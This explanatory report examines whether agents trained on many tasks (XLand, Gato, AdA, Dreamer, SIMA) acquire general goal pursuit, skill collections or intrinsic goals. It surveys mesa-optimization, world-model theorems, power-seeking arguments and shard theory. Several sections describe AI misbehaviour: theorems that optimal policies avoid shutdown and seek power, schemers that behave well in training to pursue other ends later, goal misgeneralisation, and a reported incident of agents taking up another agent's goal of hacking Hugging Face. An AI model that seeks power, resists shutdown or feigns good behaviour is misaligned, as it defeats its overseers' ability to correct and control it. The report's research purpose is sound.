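# Do agents trained on many tasks learn to pursue goals in general? Evidence from XLand, Gato, SIMA and other generalist agents

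## Generalist agents and the question they are used to answer

A generalist agent is an AI system that uses one set of learned parameters to carry out many different tasks, often in different environments. The best-known game-playing systems of the 2010s were specialists. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it had to learn each game separately and from scratch. DeepMind tried to remove this limit in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). Since then, several groups have trained one network on hundreds, thousands or millions of tasks, hoping that it would also handle tasks it had not been trained on.

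Researchers disagree about what a network trained on many tasks has learned. Some think that enough variety in training produces a flexible ability to pursue goals. Others expect it to produce many task-specific habits. A third group thinks the agent is skilled at reaching goals, but that the goals belong to whoever writes its instructions.

### Reward, episodes and demonstrations

In machine learning, an agent is anything that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions in response. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds goal-directed behaviour in every leading definition of agency that it compares. The broader definition suits this report better, because under the narrower one, calling a system an agent would already imply that it pursues goals.

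For a household robot with a camera, wheels and an arm, the observations are camera images and the actions are small movements. The robot's policy is the learned rule that maps its history of observations and actions to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h and the current task g. An episode is one run from a starting situation to a stopping point, after which the next run starts afresh. Reward is a number that a grader, usually a short program, assigns to each step.

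A maze experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how these parts fit together. The agent starts somewhere in an 8-by-8 maze that contains a goal object, such as a red cross. Touching the cross gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 moves if the agent hasn't reached the cross. An agent that reaches it on its fifth move therefore scores 0.6, one that reaches it on its tenth scores 0.1, and one that never reaches it scores −20.

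Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy to raise its expected total reward. The agent acts, the grader scores its behavior, and the algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent doesn't have to be shown how to do the task or see its score. In XLand, DeepMind's generated 3D playground, the grader gives 1 for every step at which the player's goal holds and 0 otherwise, over episodes of 900 steps (about two minutes). Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, left this reward out of what the player observes. The reward was used to adjust the policy, but the definition of reinforcement learning does not settle whether an agent also comes to aim at reward.

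Behaviour cloning trains a policy without reward. Researchers record people or other programs doing the task and train the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action, choosing weights that maximise the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all recorded steps. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is efficient and stable when good recordings exist. Zhu lists its weaknesses. The recordings must cover a wide enough range of situations. A cloned policy also acts on histories that its own actions produce, so one small error can lead to a situation no demonstrator encountered, where another error is more likely. And because the policy is trained to match the demonstrator, nothing in the training pushes it to do better. Reinforcement learning rewards an outcome, such as a cup reaching the sink, however the agent achieves it, whereas behaviour cloning scores only how well the agent's actions match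 the demonstrator's. This difference may bear on whether agents learn goals, but it does not show that reinforcement learning must produce goals or that behaviour cloning must produce habits. A person's movements carry a good deal of information about what the person was trying to do, and an agent can earn a reward by habit if the same actions always earn it.

### Goal inputs and distributions of tasks

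A policy with many tasks, unlike one with a single task, usually needs an instruction, because the same kitchen can call for washing up or for making tea. The goal input is the part of the policy's input that states the current goal. In XLand it is a logical formula that uses "and" and "or" to join simple relations such as *near*, *on*, *see* and *hold*. For example, the goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or to see the opponent. Each player receives only its own formula. Other systems take a typed sentence, a picture or a short demonstration as the goal input.

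The task distribution is the range of tasks an agent can be trained on and how often each kind comes up. Writing tasks by hand quickly becomes impractical, so many projects use procedural generation, in which a program makes the worlds and the goals. In XLand, a task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. There are billions of possible combinations, and each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million of them. Sampling tasks at random is inefficient because most are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so XLand's training process kept changing the distribution as the agents improved. More recently, the generator can also be a learned model. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a system that simulates interactive worlds in real time.

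To find out what an agent can do beyond its training, researchers test it on held-out tasks, which they have kept out of the training set. The term covers both tasks that closely resemble the training tasks and tasks that differ greatly from them. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), a report on an agent that plays commercial video games from screen images, separates two cases. In games the agent has trained on, the tests start from saved positions absent from the training data, but the menus, maps and items are familiar. In wholly held-out games, such as the Viking survival game ASKA, the visuals, menus and mechanics are also new.

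Success on a held-out task can also come about in more than one way. Zero-shot success means success on the first attempt, with no practice. Adaptation means getting better with practice, and the practice may or may not change the network. Fine-tuning changes it, by further training on the new task. The agent AdA, which *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced, adapts with its weights fixed. Its makers, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, gave it several trials at the same task within an episode, resetting the world between trials but leaving the agent's memory intact. They trained it by meta-reinforcement learning, that is, over very many tasks with reward for learning each new one quickly. Some of the rules of its world were hidden, so that a first trial might have to go into finding out which objects combine. (The usual name for such learning from memory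 is in-context reinforcement learning.)

### Why it matters what the agents learned

A well-known argument for risk from advanced AI starts from the premise that training by default produces systems that pursue goals. The second premise is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve if the system is switched off, so systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calls goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI, and if the first premise is false, much of the argument fails. Generalist agents provide evidence about that premise because their developers trained them on many tasks and then measured how they behaved. However, an agent that can competently pursue whatever goal it is given can be dangerous even without a goal of its own.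 *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal.

### Three meanings of "it pursues goals"

Suppose a household robot is trained in thousands of generated kitchens. In nearly all of them, there is a dirty cup on the table and the instruction is to put it in the sink. The robot is then given the same instruction in a real kitchen, and it puts the cup in the sink. An observer who says the robot pursued a goal could mean at least three different things, and the episode is consistent with all of them.

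The robot may have a *skill collection*. A cup on a table triggers a grasp, a cup in the gripper triggers driving towards the shiny basin, and the basin at close range triggers letting go. Each behaviour works because the situation resembles training, and no general procedure for reaching goals connects them. The instruction might be another trigger, or it might have no effect. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, the report on the first SIMA agent, that an agent given a knife, a cutting board and a carrot can work out what to do without reading the instruction.

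Or the robot may have *goal-conditioned competence*, meaning that over a wide range of goals, it brings about the outcome that the goal input specifies. If the instruction changes to "put the cup on the windowsill", the robot puts the cup there, and if the instruction names the cupboard, it puts the cup in the cupboard. This doesn't require the robot to have any kind of preference about which goal it is given.

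The strongest claim is that the robot has an *intrinsic goal*, an outcome it pursues across situations even when no input names it. Perhaps thousands of kitchens have left it working towards bare tables. It then clears tables when nobody has asked, and when told to lay the table for dinner it lays it badly, or clears it again afterwards. (This is different from the "intrinsic motivation" of the technical literature, where designers add a reward for novelty or curiosity to make an agent explore.)

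*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Since the choice of what to prefer is arbitrary, it has to be recorded somewhere. For the robot with goal-conditioned competence, the record is the instruction, so editing the instruction changes the goal, whereas the robot with an intrinsic goal has the record somewhere in its network, where editing the instruction does not change it. The risk argument above requires something closer to an intrinsic goal, or an instruction that stays in place for a long time.

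More than one of these labels can apply to the same agent. A robot could follow most instructions competently, fall back on habit in unusual parts of the house, and also have a mild preference for bare tables.

### Four tests

One test is to give the robot a new goal, such as putting the cup on the windowsill, a place no training instruction named. A robot that has only learned a collection of skills will probably take the cup to the sink, while one with goal-conditioned competence will take it to the windowsill, provided it understands the word. If the windowsill is the only free surface in the room, the robot can succeed while ignoring the instruction, so Abi Raad and colleagues recommend trying several instructions from the same starting state. A robot whose goal is to keep tables bare would also take the cup to the windowsill, so the request is informative only if it conflicts with the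 suspected goal, as when the robot is asked to put a clean cup on the table.

One test is to put a new obstacle, such as a laundry basket, between a robot and the sink it is meant to reach. A robot that only runs triggered behaviours may drive into the basket or stop, while one that chooses actions for their outcome will go around the basket or move it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the idea that goal-directed models should adapt well off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of training. The test cannot distinguish goal-conditioned competence from an intrinsic goal, since either would lead the robot to take a detour. Failure is also ambiguous, because a robot too weak to move the basket may still have been aiming for the sink. The tester therefore has to check separately that the robot can move baskets.

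**An empty or contradictory goal input.** Leave the instruction blank with a cup on the table. A robot with an intrinsic goal of bare tables clears the cup. So, annoyingly, does a robot whose habits the sight of a cup sets off, and it takes the laundry basket to tell them apart. Goal-conditioned competence on its own predicts very little here, because the input has given it nothing to aim at. The first SIMA agent contains a version of this test in its machinery. At each step its makers compute the policy twice, with the instruction and without it, and then push the action scores further in the direction of the difference:

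π(image, language) + λ [π(image, language) − π(image, ·)]

The last term is what the agent would do if it saw the scene but received no instruction. If the bracket is close to zero, the instruction makes little difference to what the agent does, and changing λ, which scales the bracket, has little effect.

An input can contradict itself, as in "put the cup in the sink and leave it on the table". In XLand's language, a formula can require both a relation and its negation. No state satisfies such a formula, so the reward is 0 whatever the player does, and training on it could not favour one behaviour over another. The agent's response to it must come from what it learned elsewhere.

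One test of persistence is to change an agent's goal partway through a task, such as by telling a robot carrying a cup to the sink to put it back. Abi Raad and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their research environments to see whether the agent switched goals. An agent with goal-conditioned competence should switch, while one with an intrinsic goal should keep returning to the old outcome, perhaps after it has dealt with the new instruction. A collection of skills can look like persistence for a few seconds, because a routine may run to its end once started, so it matters how long the tester waits. A related test is whether the agent stops when it has finished. For some tasks, the SIMA 2 evaluations cap the number of actions an agent may take after completing the task. But the team also put stretches of inaction after finished tasks into the training data, so the agent may have learned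 to keep still by copying them.

In other contexts, persistence counts in an agent's favour. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test of Chiappetta and Mahari, which grades agents from purely reactive, through those that can restate a goal but are easily redirected, to those that keep to the goal despite distractors. A robot that ignores a barking dog and finishes with the cup rightly scores well on this scale, but ignoring its owner's change of mind is a different behaviour, so a tester has to separate distractions from new instructions.

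*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which behavioural tests like these can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design environments and put the agent in them, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They look doubtful for the household robot too, although its owner can change its environment by moving the basket. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement is possible, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal states. A precursor of this position is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, roughly the view that a system has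 goals to the extent that treating it as having them predicts what it does. Someone who accepts all of this can still use the tests to predict behaviour, such as whether the robot will go round the basket or drive into it, and people who worry about AI, or build it, want to get such predictions right.

### The main systems

The table lists the systems that provide most of the evidence. Gato is a DeepMind network that handled 604 tasks, from Atari games to captioning pictures, with one set of weights. Dreamer has two rows, one for each of two versions. The earlier version, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), is a general learning method that used the same settings on more than 150 tasks but did not train one network on all of them. Its successor, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and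 Lillicrap, 2025), takes the task as an input. Both versions practise inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action.

| System | Year | Training | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents | 2021 | Reinforcement learning on generated games and worlds | Formula in the input, from the task generator |
| Gato | 2022 | Behaviour cloning on recorded play, robot control, text and images | Context or prompt, often part of a demonstration |
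| AdA | 2023 | Meta-reinforcement learning, with repeated trials at each generated task | Encoded formula in the input |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Reinforcement learning from scratch in a learned world model | The reward alone; no goal input |
| SIMA 1 | 2024 | Behaviour cloning on human play in 3D games and research worlds | Typed instruction from a user |
| Dreamer 4 | 2025 | World model from recorded Minecraft play, then behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning on imagined play | Task label in the input, with a learned reward |
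| SIMA 2 | 2025 | Google's Gemini model, fine-tuned on human play and synthetic reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Instruction from a user, or from a second Gemini model that sets tasks |

Newer game-playing agents include Lumine, built for missions that last hours, and the agent from *ZETA* (2026), which plays the main story of *Grand Theft Auto V*.

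## The view that varied training produces general goal pursuit

Some researchers expect an agent trained on enough different tasks to learn how to pursue goals in general. They argue that no network has room for a separate behaviour for every task, and that a procedure that takes a goal and works out how to reach it needs less room than a list of behaviours. They conclude that training will produce this procedure if the tasks are varied enough, because training keeps whatever scores well across the whole task distribution.

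Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues worked out a detailed version of this view in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), two years before XLand. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it usefully keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching for a shape that works.

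### Too many tasks to memorise

If the household robot has to deal with 20 objects and 20 places, there are 400 possible instructions of the form "put this there" and 64 million ordered sequences of three. The number of goals in formal languages grows even faster. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number with up to n steps grows doubly exponentially in n. XLand also had far more possible tasks than any agent trained on, so an agent could not have covered the rest by memorising routines for whole tasks.

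However, the robot could cover all 64 million sequences with twenty habits for picking things up and twenty for delivering them, each triggered by a word in the instruction. It would still have only a collection of skills, and it might fail if a laundry basket blocked its path. Hubinger and colleagues concede a related difficulty, which is that it is unclear how to count the distinct tasks in an environment, because situations can differ in every detail and still share all their high-level features. The counting argument therefore rules out a lookup table but not a set of reusable habits.

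### Short procedures and long lists

The list of turns that solves a long, complicated maze is itself long, but a program that finds a path through any maze can be short. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a strong enough bias toward short descriptions in training could therefore produce the general path-finder, even when the agent has seen only one maze. The saving in length should be largest when tasks differ in detail but share a structure, as chess positions do. Randomly assigned labels have no shared structure, so a network that learns them gains nothing from compression.

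Their second argument concerns how training divides its effort. They measure optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose there are N tasks that each need a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. If all of it goes into tuning habits, each task gets P/N. Training can instead spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes x bits to whatever task the agent happens to face. The best x is the one that maximises

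(P − f(x))/N + x

An extra bit of search is worth adding if building it takes fewer than N bits of training. As a made-up example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 2 tasks, the best x is 1, and search supplies 1 of the roughly 500 bits each task gets. With 40 tasks, the best x is 20, and search supplies 20 of the 35 bits each task gets.

Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important is that each task needs a completely different policy. If forty habits are enough to carry out 64 million instructions, N is closer to 40 than to 64 million, and the pressure towards search is much weaker than you would expect from the number of tasks.

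They also give several reasons why training might miss a search procedure that would be worth having:

- Training methods move through small changes to the weights, nearly all of which have to improve the score. Half a search procedure may be useless, in which case training has no path to a whole one.
- Search takes time whenever the agent acts. A limit on computing time favours habits that training has worked out in advance.
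- Evolution had to describe the brain in DNA, which favours compact designs. Training sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck.

Hubinger and colleagues thought many systems of 2019 were more likely to learn a network of well-tuned heuristics than to learn to search, because their developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. Memory makes learned search more likely, because an agent that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a search. AdA is therefore a better candidate for learned search than a network that starts afresh at every step.

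### What scores well

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge, learning and perception, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. If so, nobody has to build these abilities into an agent separately, because an agent in a rich environment needs them to earn more reward. Silver and Sutton later argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI was moving beyond human data alone, towards learning from its own interactions. Sutton presented the idea in a recorded lecture, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

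TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and criticises Silver and colleagues for repeating their thesis instead of offering specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objects to the assumption that the reward can be a single number. The argument from varied training can survive both objections because it needs only the claim that training favours what scores well, which is nearly true by definition. But that claim leaves open whether general goal pursuit scores any higher than good habits.

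Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a reason to expect agents to learn goal pursuit. In a complex simulated 3D world, agents that consider the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better, and competition with other agents should reward flexible plans even more. A year later, XLand had both a 3D world and competing agents. Ngo also holds that agency "won't arise without selection for it". A system trained mainly to answer questions might come to know more than any human without pursuing any goals.

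Ngo breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time, internal coherence, and flexibility when circumstances change. Training can select for some of these and not others. For example, XLand's episodes last two minutes, so they don't directly train the agent to care about effects a year away. Ngo expects goals to extend to larger scales anyway, arguing by analogy with a single species. Humans evolved in small groups, and some of them now work for results centuries away.

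### What a competent agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that bears on whether habits could be enough. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can fully observe the current state and can reach any state from any other. In each state, each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

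Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate p̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 when the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. At depth 101, raising the failure rate to 50% raises the bound only to 0.1. Depth affects the bound far more than reliability does, except when the agent almost always fails.

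The proof relies on a choice the agent makes. Suppose the household robot grips a wet cup successfully 30% of the time. To meet its goal, it must either press a left button and then grip the cup at most r times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and then grip it more than r times. A perfectly competent robot presses right when r is small and left when r is large, switching at about r = 30. Anyone who watches which button it presses for each value of r can learn the 30% success rate without seeing any attempts.

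Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle goals of greater depth n. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent trying to achieve only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of the world.

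This proof is the best formal support for the view. It shows that an agent that succeeds at long sequences of subgoals has learned how its world works, whatever its architecture and training. It also uses only n of the possible goals, so competence at a small set of simple tasks can imply that an agent knows enough, in principle, to plan for any other.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model but leaves open what the agent does with it. The theorem therefore does not establish that the agent plans. Cifuentes extends it to policies that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, since an agent allowed to fail half the time could pick between the buttons at random and reveal nothing about its model. He also extends it to worlds that the agent can observe only in part, and this second proof illustrates the difference between having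 a model and planning with it. In the proof, an optimal agent presses the right button and then moves at random. Because it has no deadline, random movement works as well as any plan, and the agent uses its knowledge only for the first choice. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Whether a real agent plans is a question for researchers who look inside its network.

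The theorem also doesn't explain how agents become competent, because it assumes that they already are. Having a world model is different from having a goal. The agent in the theorem receives every goal through its input, and nothing in the proof implies that it prefers one to another.

### Steps that many goals share

Varied training might still push agents towards particular outcomes if those outcomes help with nearly every task. A robot with a charged battery is better placed for almost any errand. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this old idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

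POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward an optimal agent would collect, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count. The other terms subtract the reward for starting in s and put the result on a common scale. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 if it cares only about the long run.

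Suppose the robot must choose between a cupboard that locks behind it and a flat with two rooms, and will spend the rest of its time wherever it settles. For any reward function under which the cupboard is best, swapping the cupboard's reward with a room's gives another function under which that room, and so the flat, is best. If the three places have different rewards, the flat is best in two-thirds of the arrangements. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the general condition that the two actions must lead to regions the agent will not otherwise reach, and that the larger region must contain a copy of the smaller.

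Being switched off is like being in the cupboard, since no other state can be reached afterwards. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies optimal for long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, although most of them differ greatly from the game's own score. The original theorem guarantees that this tendency holds for at least half of each reward function's rearrangements, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters in a small example.

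The theorem covers optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. They describe a state where each of the best outcomes can be reached by only one action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent has great power in that state, but a real agent would never find those actions. Even for an optimal agent, more power is not always worth the delay. In another example, going north gives access to three end states instead of two, but north is optimal for only a third of reward functions because the other route reaches two of the three more directly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, extends the theory to learned policies.

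A harder problem for this argument is that "most reward functions" gives every rearrangement equal weight, while developers choose their rewards deliberately. Training strengthens a shared step only if that step increases reward during training. If every practice errand takes two minutes and starts with a full battery, training won't teach the robot to charge itself, however useful charging would be if the robot ran for longer.

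### What to expect of generalist agents

If the argument is right, success on held-out tasks should grow with the variety of training tasks, and narrowly trained agents should behave more like collections of habits. A robot that can open cupboards and carry cups should manage an unfamiliar errand that combines the two. If a laundry basket is in the way, the robot should go around it. When it fails, it should usually be because it doesn't know something about the world or can't physically do what the errand requires. Extra time to compute should help an agent on new tasks, since it works out part of what to do while acting. Researchers should also find that the network contains a model of the world and uses it to run something like a search.

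These are predictions of goal-conditioned competence. Predicting intrinsic goals takes a further argument, because a search procedure can take its objective from the instruction as easily as from its own weights. Training on varied goals even discourages a fixed goal, since an agent that pursues one loses reward whenever an instruction conflicts with it. The exceptions are outcomes that help with almost every task. Ngo suggests that an agent always rewarded for gathering resources might come to pursue them for their own sake. So if varied training does produce intrinsic goals, the robot with a blank instruction should be more likely to charge its battery than to clear the table.

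## The view that varied training produces collections of skills

In practice, reinforcement learning makes very many small changes to one network's weights, each in response to something the network has just done. Researchers who start from this process tend to expect it to produce a large collection of behaviours, each triggered by the kind of situation in which it earned reward during training. In the argument for general goal pursuit, by contrast, training selects the kind of agent that scores best.

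### What a reward changes

In the simplest policy-gradient method, an action a changes the network's weights w by

Δw = α · R · ∇ log π(a | h, g)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the total reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. Practical versions subtract the reward the agent could have expected, so that actions followed by less than that become less likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier. A robot that earns reward by dropping a cup in the sink becomes more likely to repeat those movements in that kitchen. Because it uses the same weights in every kitchen, the movements also become more likely in kitchens that look similar.

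Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds on this mechanism. Suppose a person trains a robot to clear up trash by pressing a button whenever a piece lands in the can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has never strengthened a plan about the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose to get reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and he doesn't expect training to produce one by default.

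Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't necessarily mean the agents aim at reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal.

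The second answer is better, but it also applies to skill collections. An agent that aims at the goal and an agent whose habits happen to reach it get the same reward, so selection cannot separate them. Turner also describes the mature robot as steering towards a future in which the trash has been put away, which is close to an intrinsic goal. He argues only against reward as the agent's goal, and leaves open whether the agent has other goals.

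On this view, a network ends up with a collection of skills because of the order in which it learns. A new network has no search procedure for training to strengthen, but it does react at random, and some of these reactions work. Once they earn most of the available reward, little is left to favour anything more elaborate. Turner suggests that training extends what a network already has more easily than it builds something new. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves needs only a small change to run from bears.

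### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope applied the same idea to people. A summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by past rewards. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, gain influence in similar situations.

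A shard can be a triggered routine, such as telling a joke on seeing a friend's name, or it can involve pursuing an outcome. The friend's name might instead lead someone to plan a visit, rebook a cancelled train and bring a present. That person is pursuing an outcome, although only when something reminds them of it. Shard theory therefore covers a range between a skill collection and an intrinsic goal, and an experiment that supports the theory may support either.

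Turner supervised one such experiment, reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Mini and colleagues studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated mazes. During training, the network earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. Mini and colleagues then observed the network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese, and sometimes it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Researchers call the second behaviour goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation.

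Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used only three distances in each maze was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes split, which improved the predictions even after accounting for the number of steps along the path. An agent that weighed the effort of fetching the cheese would have no use for the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

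This is good evidence for triggers, but the cheese triggers a pursuit through a maze the network has never seen, which is hard to describe as a fixed routine. The training also varied only the walls, which changed 100,000 times while the cheese barely moved, so someone who believes in varied training could reasonably reply that the developers varied the wrong thing.

### Counting goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a different route to goal-directed AI. Some people argue that advanced systems will probably be schemers, which behave well in training in order to pursue other ends later, because many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 pairs could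 give any answer at all to the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit its training data perfectly is

19,999^99,999,008

Almost none of these functions adds correctly, yet trained networks do generalise to sums they haven't seen. Predicting from a count of functions would lead us to expect, wrongly, that trained networks almost never learn to add.

The parody also weakens any forecast that agents will seek power because most reward functions favour it. It gives no help to the opposite side, though, since nobody may now argue that habits are likely because there are more ways to have habits than to plan. If anything, the addition example is awkward for a crude version of the skills view, because training found something more general than 992 memorised answers. (A rule for carrying digits is general without being a search for ways to reach a goal.)

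Belrose and Pope also reject what they call goal realism, the idea that a system contains a goal that explains its behaviour. They hold that an AI learns many context-triggered heuristics, which people may or may not find it convenient to sum up as a goal. Their engineering argument, which they take from Beren Millidge, is that specialised systems are more efficient. A system with a separate "goal slot" and an all-purpose engine for achieving whatever is in it has to carry information that is useless for its present goal but might matter for another. A specialised system can leave that information out and exploit the regularities of its one task.

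This seems right for a network that does one job, but it is much less convincing for XLand, where the developers gave the agent an input for its goal and changed that goal from task to task. Information that is useless for the present goal helps the agent earn reward a few episodes later, when the goal is different.

They also argue that finding a search procedure inside a network would not settle the matter. In their example, a hospital system has a language model generate N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each leads to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest chance. They argue that raising N would produce plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning schemes to prevent lawsuits. The example is fair, but it depends on the classifier not having been trained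 together with the search. An agent whose reward depended on patients recovering would lose reward by cleaning endlessly, at least in the situations that came up during training.

### Gato as a games console

After DeepMind presented Gato in May 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of its executives, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that progress was now about scale. Within days, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, replied in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the approach a substitute for intelligence, built from huge amounts of data, and quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* reported that Yann LeCun of Meta, who is not an ally of Marcus, also thought the field was missing "fundamental concepts".

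The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, as opposed to one game that a person can play in 600 ways. It also quoted the researcher Mike Cook, who warned that an outsider might expect Gato to pick up another ten or fifty tasks easily, which it couldn't. The console comparison is the most useful version of the complaint because researchers can test it. If it is right, training Gato on a new task shouldn't improve its performance on old ones, and Gato shouldn't be able to do tasks it wasn't trained on.

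Other criticisms are less relevant to the question. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus noted that two of Gato's top three captions for a photograph of a pitcher mentioned players who weren't in it. That shows unreliability, but a system that can plan could also misread images. His better example is a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign. It could recognise people and stop signs separately, but it failed to slow down for the unfamiliar combination. A skills view predicts this sort of failure, although one incident with a driving system is weak evidence about agents trained on hundreds of tasks.

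The Next Web also complained that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had built an AI that could learn new things without training. The following year, AdA did this with fixed weights within its own generated world.

### Fetch, stack and hide

Suppose developers train the household robot in thousands of generated playrooms with three kinds of instruction. "Fetch" means bringing an object to a mat by the door. "Stack" means putting one block on another. "Hide" means putting an object out of view of a camera above the door, and every playroom has a wooden box the robot can use for this. After training, the robot succeeds nearly every time.

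The robot can be described as a planner or as a set of routines. If it is a planner, it has a model of how objects move and what blocks the camera's view. When told "hide the ball", it predicts where several courses of action would leave the ball and takes one that ends with the ball out of sight. If it is a set of routines, the word "hide" and a ball on the floor trigger a grasp. The same word and a ball in the gripper trigger a drive to the box, and being at the box triggers letting go.

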